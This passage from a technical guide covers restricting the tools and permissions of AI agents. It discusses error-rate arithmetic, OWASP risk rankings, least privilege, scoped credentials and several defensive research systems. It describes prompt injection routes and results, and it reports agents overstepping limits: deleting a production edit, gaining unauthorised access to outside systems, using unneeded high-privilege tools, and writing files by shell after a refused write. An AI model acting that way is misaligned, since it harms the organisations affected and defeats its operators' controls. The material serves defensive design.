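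Availability failures are the easiest to notice. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, so the show could not air. Integrity failures can last longer because nothing stops working. If the report agent reduced some sales figures by 2%, the weekly report would still appear on Monday, and after a few months every backup might contain the wrong figures.

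Actions that affect other organisations are also hard to reverse. Restoring the report agent's files would not retrieve an email, cancel a payment or withdraw a statement to the police. The Cline developers could replace the package on the public download site but had no control over computers that had already installed it.

### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely makes a damaging error can still be likely to make one eventually, because it takes so many actions. Suppose that each action has a probability *p* of causing damage and that errors are independent, meaning that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that *n* actions in a row all go well is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability of at least one damaging error. For an invented rate of one in 1,000, over 1,000 actions:

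```
1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63
```

The expected number of errors in 1,000 actions is one, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some sets of 1,000 actions contain two or more errors and others none. If the report agent makes 20 tool calls every Monday, it makes 1,040 in a year, and the probability rises to about 65%. The next table shows the chance of at least one damaging error for other error rates and numbers of actions.

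| Actions | One error per 1,000 | One error per 10,000 | One error per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

Making the model ten times more reliable therefore gains nothing if the company also gives it ten times as much work.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the model works from the text of its earlier steps. If that text wrongly describes the live database as a test copy, every later command may have the wrong target. Suppose this happens on one Monday in a hundred, each of the 20 actions that day has a 10% chance of causing damage, and all other Mondays are safe. The average is still one error per 1,000 actions. Over 50 Mondays, or 1,000 actions, the chance of any damage is about 36%, compared with 63% if errors were independent. But when damage occurs, the average number of damaging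 actions is 2.8 instead of 1.6.

Errors can also cluster because several runs share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The incidents average one per 120 million transcripts, but all four came from tests built by the same partner, which told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

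The rate was very different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that were outside the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access. As in the other tests, the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that accompany released models.

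These two rates do not measure the same thing, because the models and tests were different and only 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts showed enough sign of internet access to get a second review. But a developer who knew only the first rate would have badly mispredicted the result of the institute's test. An average over many tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will behave when it repeats one task every week. If the model does worse than average on that task, the 63% calculated from the average may be far too low.

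Any such count also depends on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but it missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth.

An error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often attacks will succeed. An attacker chooses the text, can try again after a failure and can reuse whatever works. Many companies also run the same model, so a comment that manipulates one company's agent might work against all the others in the same week.

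### What OWASP's incident record shows

OWASP's August 2026 list is the first edition to use incident records as well as a vote among practitioners. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these incidents, 6,639 had enough detail. The project limited the incident data to a quarter of the weight in each final ranking so that one unusual year could not override the practitioners' vote. According to the project's leaders, a quarter is enough to move an entry when the vote and the incident data differ widely.

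| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain (unsafe models, data or software from others) | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning (tampering with what a model learns) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (uncontrolled use that runs up costs or blocks a service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
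| Hidden context exposure (revealing instructions that users should not see) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in the indexes used to find relevant text) | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Misinformation's rank differed most between the vote and the incident record. Invicti says it was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the record. Prompt injection came first in the vote, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be true, but the count would also be low if such attacks were rare, or if reports recorded the damage and not the text that led to it.

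The case for taking excessive agency seriously depends less on explaining a gap between expert judgment and the record. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls it the risk on which the two agree most clearly. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so Bargury has an interest in the result, but the agreement is still some evidence that the vote reflects more than a fashionable worry.

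Improper output handling's lower rank does not mean that it now causes less damage, because the ranking only orders risks relative to one another. OWASP also changed its method and widened the definitions of several entries between the two editions, which may explain some of the changes in rank.

The 6,639 incidents cannot be converted into an error rate like the one calculated above, because nobody knows how many agents were running or how many actions they took. Public records are also selective. A vulnerability database lists flaws in products, including some that nobody has exploited, but a company whose agent deletes its own sales table has no obligation to tell anyone.

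Classifying the incidents takes judgment, because a single event may involve a malicious email, an unnecessary tool and an account with too many permissions. In the Mexican breach, the attackers used the model as their own tool. An OWASP round-up of incidents still attributes the breach partly to excessive agency, according to Claw Times, which could mislead readers into thinking that an organisation had given its agent too much power.

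Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its new rank. He told ReversingLabs that a system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security flaws, and that restricting that agency could leave the system less secure. This is a good reason not to restrict every agent equally. But OWASP's category covers only powers beyond what the task needs, and an agent whose task is to repair code needs permission to change it. The report agent's task doesn't include repairing code, so its first version has excessive agency because it can change all the developer's source code.

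## Removing a capability

The most direct remedy for excessive functionality is to remove the capability, which means deleting its function from the harness. Once the function is gone, no text from the model can make it run.

Hiding a function from the model is weaker than removing it. If a developer leaves the function's schema out of the list that the harness sends to the model but keeps its code, a tool call could still run it, because the harness finds functions by name. The model might generate the name without having seen it or copy it from an injected comment. The harness must therefore also refuse every call to a function that is not on the current list.

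A model that has been told not to use a function can still call it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models avoid higher-privilege tools they don't need. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three low-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete the task. Six of the 11 models used a higher-privilege tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Temporary failures such as connection errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 began with a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but in 35 it switched to one after trying two of the low-privilege tools.

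Instructions to prefer low privileges helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Special training reduced how often one small model, Qwen3-8B, used unnecessary privileges, from 65% of scenarios to 27%.

### Least privilege and the case for removal

Deleting unneeded functions applies the principle of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". According to the passage, which Levchenko (2017) reprints in the lecture slides *Principles*, this limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the ways in which privileged programs can interfere with each other. It also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege.

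Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "capability" more narrowly, to mean an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder access to a particular object. Hardy proposed this kind of ticket as the remedy for the confused compiler.

Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to grant access only where a rule permits it, instead of allowing everything that no rule forbids. If a developer forgets to permit something, a legitimate request fails and somebody soon notices, whereas access that the developer forgot to forbid may go unnoticed for years because it succeeds. A harness follows this principle when it starts with no tools and the developer adds each one for a reason. Otherwise, unneeded tools can accumulate. OWASP describes a developer who tries an extension, chooses a better one, and leaves the original available to the agent.

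Nobody can guarantee what a model will write, but no output can run a function that the harness lacks. Keeping a function that the task does not need therefore adds risk without benefit.

Good evidence shows that output cannot be guaranteed. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports tests of four models on 100 ordinary requests, each combined with five injected instructions. The attacks succeeded 91% of the time on average when the agent chose its actions one step at a time, and 79% when it made a plan first. Success rates are much lower for other models and attacks, and two models in the TicketOracle experiment resisted every attempt. But the argument holds as long as some failures remain possible, and a limited number of successful refusals cannot rule them out.

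Developers need to know the task well to judge whether a function is unnecessary. An agent that writes a weekly report does much the same work each time, so its developer can list the actions it needs. The developer of a general office assistant cannot predict every request, and a function that nobody used last month may be essential tomorrow. Functions also differ in how much risk they carry, and removing one that returns today's date would reduce the risk by almost nothing.

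Developers removed a capability from a server that let agents use Git, a program that tracks versions of files. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail*, a record in the US vulnerability database, one tool could create a Git repository in any folder the server could access, and the server's other tools could then operate on that folder. The developers deleted the tool instead of adding a path check, because the server was meant to work only with existing repositories.

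### Reach: what the remaining tools can do

Deleting a function does not always prevent its effects, because the model may be able to produce them with another tool. An agent's *reach* is the set of effects that its remaining tools can produce, alone or in combination, and that the operating system permits its process to carry out:

```
reach(T) = effects(T) ∩ permitted
```

Here *T* is the set of tools, *effects(T)* is everything those tools could do if nothing stopped them, and *permitted* is everything the operating system would allow the process to do. The symbol ∩ means that an effect must be in both sets. Deleting a tool makes the agent safer only if the agent can then no longer do something harmful that it could do before.

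A general shell can start almost any program, so an agent with one can do nearly everything the operating system permits. Suppose the report agent had a `write_file` tool as well as its shell. Deleting `write_file` would remove little, because the model could still write a file with `echo` and `>`, as in the first section. Agents have done much the same in tests after a harness refused a write.

The same applies to most of a coding agent's tools. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) point out in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* that Claude Code's tools for reading, searching, finding and writing files all have simple shell equivalents. Its editing tool replaces an exact piece of text, which is more awkward in a shell but still possible.

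Their experiment shows how little it matters to take these tools away. They ran Claude Code and Codex CLI on 93 computing tasks and 100 bug fixes from real software projects. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of three sets of tools:

- its normal tools;
- a shell and tools for reading and searching, without the tools for editing and writing files;
- a single tool that ran Python and shell code.

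The share of tasks completed differed by less than three percentage points between these arrangements. A bug fix requires changes to files, so the agents without editing tools must have made the changes another way. Deleting the editing tools would therefore have achieved almost nothing as a security measure. The study was about cost, and the single tool made some work cheaper, by about 25% for Claude Code on computing tasks and 20% for Codex on bug fixes.

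The experiment also shows how removing a tool differs from telling an agent not to use it. Codex had no setting to turn off its patching tool, so the researchers told it in the prompt not to use it. Codex mostly complied, but the tool was still available. In the runs they checked, Codex used it 11 times in total under the two restricted arrangements, compared with 344 times under the normal one.

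Tools can also be more dangerous together than separately. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes several flaws in the same Git server, including the one that led to the tool's deletion. An attacker could use these flaws through prompt injection to execute code if the agent also had a server for working with files. A developer who reviewed each server separately could miss this, so the review has to consider everything the agent can use together.

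### The report agent without its shell

The report agent's queries are the same every week. The developer can therefore move them into the harness, which runs them on Monday morning and puts the results in its first message to the model. The results still include customers' comments, because the report summarises complaints. The developer then replaces the shell with a function that only saves a report:

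```python
def save_report(week: int, text: str):
    if not 1 <= week <= 53:
        raise ValueError("week must be from 1 to 53")
    path = f"/home/dev/reports/week-{week}.txt"
    with open(path, "w") as report:
        report.write(text)
```

The model supplies the week number and the text, and the function builds the path. The harness accepts no other tool call.

| What the model's output could do | With `run_shell` | With only `save_report` |
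|---|---|---|
| Delete the developer's home folder | Yes | No |
| Read source code and saved keys | Yes | No |
| Change or delete database tables | Yes | No, because the harness runs only the developer's queries |
| Send customer data to an outside address | Yes | Not directly, though the model can put the data in a report that somebody later shares |
| Overwrite an earlier report | Yes | Yes, by giving that report's week number |
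| Save a false total or a stranger's message | Yes | Yes |

A hostile comment can still influence what the managers read, but neither an attack nor a model error can now delete the sales table.

The operating system's permissions have not changed. The harness still runs under the developer's identity and still has the database administrator's password. The agent can do less only because the harness restricts it, so a flaw in the harness, such as a path traversal vulnerability, could restore some of the capabilities the developer removed.

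Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's advice to phone app developers, also recommends single-purpose tools. It contrasts a tool that reads one type of user setting with one that can execute any shell command. However, a tool's name doesn't guarantee that the tool is limited to one purpose. OWASP gives the example of an extension that is meant to run one specific shell command but doesn't block others.

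Single-purpose tools take up the developer's time and make the agent less flexible. If a manager asks for sales by product instead of by region, the first version of the report agent could write a new query immediately, but the new version has to wait for the developer to add one.

### Programs in a restricted language

A restricted language can restore some of that flexibility. If the managers ask for a different calculation every week, the model could write a short program for each one in a version of Python that has arithmetic, lists and loops but cannot open files, start other programs or connect to the internet.

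Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, built a system of this kind at the bank Capital One. STELP processes a program in four steps:

1. It parses the program into a syntax tree.
2. It checks the tree against a list of language features that the developer permits.
3. It executes the program one statement at a time, refusing functions and libraries that are not on the developer's lists and enforcing limits on time and repetition.
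4. If it stops the program, a second language model explains the problem so that the first can try again.

STELP blocks the function that LangChain's filter missed, because that function is not on its list of permitted functions. This is an example of fail-safe defaults. For the safety test, the researchers permitted 25 built-in functions and eight libraries. None of the built-in functions could open a file.

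STELP was tested on 164 safe programs and 470 unsafe versions. A language model had made the unsafe versions by adding faults, such as endless loops and attempts to read system files, and people had checked the results. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and correctly ran 98.1% of the safe ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that searches code for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

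The comparison favours STELP, because the researchers chose its settings to allow what the safe test programs needed. A company's own programs might need other functions, and allowing each one would let programs do more. The unsafe programs were also short exercises with known types of fault, which are an easier test than deliberate attempts to find a flaw in STELP itself.

The study does not measure how many tasks an agent can complete under these restrictions. The nearest evidence comes from the repair step, where a model given feedback rewrote 90.2% of the programs acceptably in fewer than two retries, but 8% took more than ten. The median delay was 0.19 milliseconds, and the maximum was about half a second.

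### Showing a tool only when a step needs it

Some tasks need a dangerous tool for only one step. An assistant that replies to email has to send a message eventually, but not while it reads the inbox. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) treats each visible tool as temporary authority. Its method, risk-aware causal gating, recalculates the list of visible tools before every step.

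The developer first describes each tool by the facts it needs, the facts it establishes and its level of risk. Reading a message is low risk, moving a file is medium, and sending a message or transferring money is high. Medium- and high-risk tools also require an authorisation fact, such as "the recipient is confirmed". The harness then does the following at each step:

1. It searches for the best sequence of tools from the current state to the goal.
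2. It takes the next tool or tools in that sequence.
3. It withholds any medium- or high-risk tool whose authorisation fact is missing.
4. If no tool is left, it offers the safest one that can establish the missing fact, such as a request for confirmation. If there is none, it asks for outside help.

The best sequence is the one with the lowest score:

```
score = number of steps + λ × total risk penalty
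```

A low-risk tool has a penalty of 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer sets λ according to how much extra work is worth doing to avoid risk. Suppose one route has one low-risk step and one high-risk step, and another has four low-risk steps. The first scores 2 + 4λ and the second scores 4, so the harness chooses the longer route when λ is above 0.5.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks involving calendars, email and files. They wrote three injected instructions for each of 80 tasks, giving 240 attacks. Their main test used a simple program instead of a language model. The program followed every injected instruction for which the necessary tool was visible to it.

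| How the harness chose which tools to show | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's words | 100% | 100% |
| Every tool that could run at that step | 75% | 100% |
| Only the next tool needed, ignoring risk | 25% | 100% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 0.5 | 0% | 89% |
| Risk-aware gating, λ = 2 | 0% | 100% |

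With λ at 0.5, the harness sometimes chose a dangerous shortcut and then withheld the tool that the shortcut required, so half of the tasks that needed an authorised action failed. With λ at 2, it took the longer route and all of those tasks succeeded.

Iyer and Babu repeated the comparison with seven real language models. Showing only the next tool allowed 25% of the attacks on every model, and risk-aware gating allowed none. With the risk check, every model completed all the tasks that needed an authorised action, using 17% more tokens on average than without it. The identical attack rates are weak evidence about the models, because a quarter of the attacked tasks were built around a dangerous shortcut. The task completion result is more informative, but Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks themselves and have not yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

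The protection fails if an attacker can forge an authorisation fact. When the researchers let injected text mark a recipient as confirmed, the attack success rate returned to 25%. The method also doesn't prevent bad arguments to a tool that is already visible, so once the assistant may send email, an injected instruction could still change the message.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such methods by the attacks they prevent, how often they refuse legitimate actions, and how much work they make for users. Iyer and Babu measured refusals, but not how users would respond to frequent confirmation requests. Users who approve these requests without reading them could authorise an attack.

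### Do coding agents need to run code?

Critics of removal can reasonably object that coding agents are useful because they can execute code. An agent that runs tests can find and correct mistakes in its first attempt. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rely heavily on running tests, with an average of 8.8 test runs per task across 7,745 published records of agents' work.

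To measure how much running tests helped, the researchers then had three agents each try to fix 200 bugs under five sets of rules, from a ban on running tests to unlimited testing, for a total of 3,000 attempts. Claude Code fixed 63% of the bugs under the ban and 64% without restrictions, while the ban reduced its token use by 56% and its working time by 48%. Across Claude Code and Codex, the average difference in success rate was 1.25 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

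One explanation is that the agents often made the right change on the first attempt. Claude Code and Codex made only one edit in 54% to 66% of their cases. When these agents ran tests and still failed, their own tests had usually passed, so they had not revealed the error.

These results do not show that an agent can do without a shell, because the agents could still use shell commands to read and search files, and could run simple Python commands. Under the ban, the prompt told them not to run the project's tests, and the researchers did not install the software that the tests needed. This removed most of the feedback the agents would get from running code but left most of their access in place. The researchers also enforced the ban through the tools of the open-source agent OpenCode, with the same result, but OpenCode fixed only about 10% of the bugs either way.

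*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) gives some support to both sides. A model trained to repair software without executing it fixed up to 49.1% of the bugs in a standard test. Models trained to run tests took more steps but could check their fixes against the results. A developer might accept the extra steps for a change that nobody else will review.

Removing the shell prevents an agent from executing code immediately, but an agent that can edit source code still writes programs that other people run. If it changes a test or an installation script, that code may run later under the developer's identity. Someone has to review the change before it runs, or run it in a place where it can do little damage.

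Other tasks consist almost entirely of running programs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes Terminal-Bench, a test whose tasks include building a Linux kernel from source and setting up a Git server that publishes to a website. An agent without code execution could only explain how to do these things.

Removal works best when a developer can list the necessary actions in advance and write a function for each one, as with weekly reports, email summaries and order lookups. A restricted language suits calculations that change from week to week. Many bug fixes need only tools for reading and editing, if someone tests the result elsewhere. An agent that builds software, manages servers or investigates unfamiliar faults needs to run programs that nobody can list in advance. Its developer has to leave it a shell or something equally powerful, and can only limit which files,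 network connections and accounts the agent can use.

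## Limiting a capability: files, commands, network and credentials

The report agent has to read sales data and save files even without its shell. When a task needs a capability, the developer can still limit the capability's scope, meaning the files, commands, hosts, accounts and times for which it works.

### Writing the scope down

A scope is easiest to check as a set of rules with four parts: who may act (the subject), what they may do (the action), what they may do it to (the object) and when (the time). The report agent needs only this:

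| Subject | Action | Object | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report agent | Read | The sales table, except customers' names | Mondays, 06:00 to 07:00 |
| Report agent | Create | New text files in the reports folder, up to 100 kB each | Mondays, 06:00 to 07:00 |
| Report agent | Contact | No host | At any time |

The harness blocks everything else. The last row covers connections that the model could request. The harness itself still connects to the database and to the company that runs the model, but the developer hard-codes both addresses.

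The report agent's developer can write these rules once. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a harder case. A user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that scope before the user asked. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the scope has to change again, when the agent's context may already contain text from strangers. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

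### Checking a file write

Suppose the managers want a separate report for each region, and the developer lets the model name the files. The function that saves them now has more to check:

```python
from pathlib import Path

REPORTS = Path("/home/dev/reports").resolve()

def save_report(name: str, text: str):
    if len(text.encode()) > 100_000:
        raise ValueError("report is over 100 kB")
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
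    if path.parent != REPORTS or path.suffix != ".txt":
        raise ValueError("not a text file in the reports folder")
    with open(path, "x") as report:
        report.write(text)
```

`resolve()` finds the path's final location, as in the defence against path traversal. It has to run before the check because a symbolic link (an entry that points to another file or folder) inside the reports folder can lead outside it.

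The function then compares the whole parent folder, because `/home/dev/reports-old` begins with the same characters as `/home/dev/reports` but is a different folder. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of design decisions and common mistakes, warns that a test of only the path's first characters can give a folder with a similar name the trust meant for another.

The mode `"x"` creates a new file and fails if the name is already in use. The previous version used `"w"`, so a mistake or a hostile comment could have led the agent to overwrite an earlier report. Now the worst result is an unwanted extra file, which somebody can delete, but the agent can no longer correct a saved report.

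The size limit prevents one runaway reply from filling the disk. The harness should also limit the number of files per run, because thousands of small files can fill it too.

Another process could replace the reports folder with a link after the check but before the write. The report agent has no tool for doing this, but a coding agent with a shell does. The kernel can close this gap by applying the rule when it opens the file.

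A rule that forbids access to a path can also fail if the agent can rename the file or a parent folder, because the rule then no longer matches. Joshi recommends that the rule also forbid renaming, removing or creating the path and its parent folders. This advice comes from work on a single harness, and Joshi had not confirmed the whole rule by testing.

### When a write becomes execution

Some files contain instructions that a trusted program will later follow. A shell runs the commands in its start-up file whenever the user opens a terminal. A build tool runs the commands in a build script, and Git can run scripts called hooks when a developer commits a change. Many editors load settings files that can specify a program to run.

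An agent without a shell can still write commands into these files, as it can into source code. The commands run later as whichever user opens the terminal or starts the build. The agent can therefore act through other programs that use the files it writes.

The defence is to make such files read-only for the agent, whichever tool it uses. Joshi recommends that harnesses check these protected paths first, so that neither a permissive mode nor an earlier approval can override the refusal. The agent's permission rules need the same protection, since the agent could otherwise edit them to grant itself more access. A downloaded project may also contain settings that start programs or grant permissions, and the harness should ignore such settings until the user chooses to trust the folder.

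Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, did not always check protected paths first. It met 11 of the 30 items on Joshi's checklist, failed 14, and was not tested on the other five. Joshi alone scored it, but the result suggests that these rules are easier to write than to apply throughout a harness.

The defence is harder to apply to coding agents because users often want them to change build scripts and tests. Start-up files, Git hooks and the agent's own settings can stay read-only in most projects. Build files need the same review as any other code the agent edits.

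A harness can record a fingerprint of an approved file and ask for approval again if the file changes. One unsolved problem, which Joshi points out, is that the fingerprint of a hook's configuration does not cover the scripts that the configuration names, so a changed script could run under the old approval.

The report agent is easier to protect because it writes only text files, in a folder from which no program loads code or settings.

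### Allowlists and denylists for commands

An allowlist lists what an agent may do, and a denylist, such as LangChain's filter for Python, lists what it may not do. The principle of fail-safe defaults favours allowlists.

The same choice arises for shell syntax. Joshi compares a denylist of unsafe syntax with a small set of permitted forms. A denylist lets unfamiliar syntax run, while a permitted set makes the harness ask the user first, which is safer but interrupts the user more often. Joshi recommends reading each command in two ways. In the strict reading, the harness approves a command only if it can interpret every character exactly as the shell would. In the broad reading, it looks for anything that might be dangerous. Crewroom did not fully meet this standard either.

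Lists of command names are weak because a name reveals little about a command's effect. `python` can do almost anything, depending on the program it runs, and `make` runs whatever the build script contains. Even `git status`, which reports the files that have changed, can start another program if the repository's configuration names one. Joshi would let `git status` run without asking only under several conditions, including that no option redirects Git to another folder or configuration and that the folder contains no unverified repository data. A command with an alarming name can also be harmless, as when `rm` deletes a temporary file.

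A useful rule has to cover the program, its arguments, the folder and any configuration the program will load. Writing such a rule is most of the work of building a single-purpose function, which would be easier to check. Denylists are still useful as a second barrier against a few actions that no task should include.

### Network destinations

A harness can limit network access by sending every connection through a proxy, a program that relays connections to approved hosts and refuses the rest. Software installations and web searches then fail until somebody approves the hosts they need. But Joshi notes that if the network stays open, the only protection against an agent sending out secrets is to hide them from it.

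A list of allowed hosts limits where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an approved mail server, through which an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a similar problem in a demonstration attack. The agent had permission to read its conversation history and to send Slack messages, but that didn't mean the user wanted the history sent to a recipient named in an injected instruction. A rule that prevents this has to cover the transfer of data between the two tools.

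Data can also leak through a web address, for example when an image loads automatically. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, suggests that a travel assistant should visit only addresses that trusted sources return, not ones it constructs itself. The report agent doesn't need to contact any outside host, so its developer doesn't have to decide which addresses are safe.

### Credentials

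The report agent still logs in to the database as an administrator. The developer can create a new account for it and grant that account one permission:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (week, region, amount, comment)
ON sales TO report_agent;
```

`SELECT` allows the account to read the listed columns. If the account has no other grants, the database engine blocks it from changing the data or reading customers' names, even if a flaw in the harness lets the model write its own query. The comments may still contain personal details, because customers can type anything.

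A short-lived credential limits the damage from a leak. Each Monday, the harness could obtain a new database password that expires after an hour, so a copy in an old log would be useless. The service that issues the passwords needs its own credentials, which the developer has to keep out of the agent's reach.

If managers later ask the agent questions directly, each query should run with the rights of the manager who asked. If the agent used a single powerful account instead, someone with fewer rights could get it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves, which is known as the confused deputy problem. For services that support it, OWASP recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access without revealing a password. The developer should request only the access scope that the task needs.

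The new account gives little protection if the agent can still read the administrator's password in the old configuration file. Joshi advises hiding the usual locations of login keys from every tool and removing variables with secret-looking names from every command's environment. Sandboxing shell commands is not enough, because a file-reading tool may run in the harness, outside the sandbox. Hiding too much can also break tools. For example, Git stops working if it cannot read its global configuration.

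An agent can sometimes use sensitive data without seeing it. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system in which a trusted program stores an invoice and gives the model a reference number and a short summary. The model can propose sending that number to an approver. A second trusted program retrieves the invoice and sends it only if the recipient and other details match a request that the policy has approved.

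The summary can still reveal something about a sensitive detail in the record. Ma and Schmid tested 122 pairs of records that differed in one such detail, and the summaries differed in about 29% of the pairs.

### Permissions that change during a task

An agent with a fixed scope keeps all its access for the whole task, even access it needs for only one step. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) uses the title phrase for temporary access that outlasts its purpose and presents PORTICO, a system that revokes it.

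For example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then make a matching change in a second file. PORTICO handles the second file as follows:

1. A written contract lists the files available at the start, the extra files that the agent may request, the events that end each permission, and the actions that are always forbidden.
2. The agent requests access to the second file. If the contract allows it, PORTICO issues a handle, an identifier that works only for that file, action and period.
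3. The agent uses the handle to read and edit the file.
4. A trusted event, such as a passing test that PORTICO ran itself, ends the permission. The handle then stops working, even if the model still remembers the file's name.

A claim by the model that it has finished cannot close or extend a permission.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second version of PORTICO that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked them. Both versions completed all ten test runs. When the agent later tried to use the old permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the second version allowed all ten. The test confirms that revocation works, but does not show how often an agent would misuse an old permission in practice.

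A broader test compared five arrangements using the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, with five runs per task. It included 17 scenarios designed to induce forbidden actions and 37 coding tasks, many of which required access beyond the initial scope.

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden action, risky scenarios | Runs completed, coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
| Fixed allowlist | 82% | 97% |
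| General sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| Narrow scope, no additions | 0% | 21% |
| Narrow scope with temporary additions | 0% | 87% |

The same contracts set the limits and defined what counted as forbidden, so the two zeros show that PORTICO enforced its contracts, but not that the contracts were right. The completion rates show more clearly why permissions may need to change, because the narrow scope blocked most of the coding work until the agent could request additions to it.

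PORTICO requires somebody to list the possible additions in advance. Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model draft the rules instead. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading mail and using Slack. It later proposes limiting the Slack recipient to the user. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may mistakenly propose allowing that too.

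Progent uses a solver, a program that decides questions of formal logic, to compare each proposal with the current policy. If *A(P)* is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

A new policy requires approval if it allows any call that the old policy did not. Limiting the Slack recipient therefore needs no approval. The model can propose more access, such as an additional tool, but it cannot grant that access itself.

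Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks on the second benchmark used tools that closely resembled legitimate ones. The researchers assumed a careless user who approved every addition to the policy. On AgentDojo, careful human review reduced successful attacks to zero, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval.

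The first policy, which the model wrote before reading any outside text, had already reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from limiting the agent to the tools and arguments that seemed necessary for the request. Progent does not protect against an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as text that persuades a shopping agent to choose one valid product over another.

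### Rules that follow untrusted text

Another approach is to restrict an agent according to what it has already read. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system based on mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and no program can change them. SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its results are trustworthy or private. It also records how information moves between users, tools and agents.

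One SEAgent rule blocks moderately or highly sensitive writes and executions after the agent has received unfiltered text from outside. Another stops the agent from sending an email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Unlike Progent, SEAgent allows an action if no rule matches. For some rules, it can ask the user, who may then permanently allow the same pattern, so its access control is not strictly mandatory.

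On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark, API-Bank, to measure its effect on ordinary work, and the share of correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3%. In another version of that test, SEAgent wrongly blocked about 5% of the tasks that needed three or more tools and none that needed fewer.

Both wrongly blocked tasks involved reading Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these errors. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use it to pass instructions to the agent.

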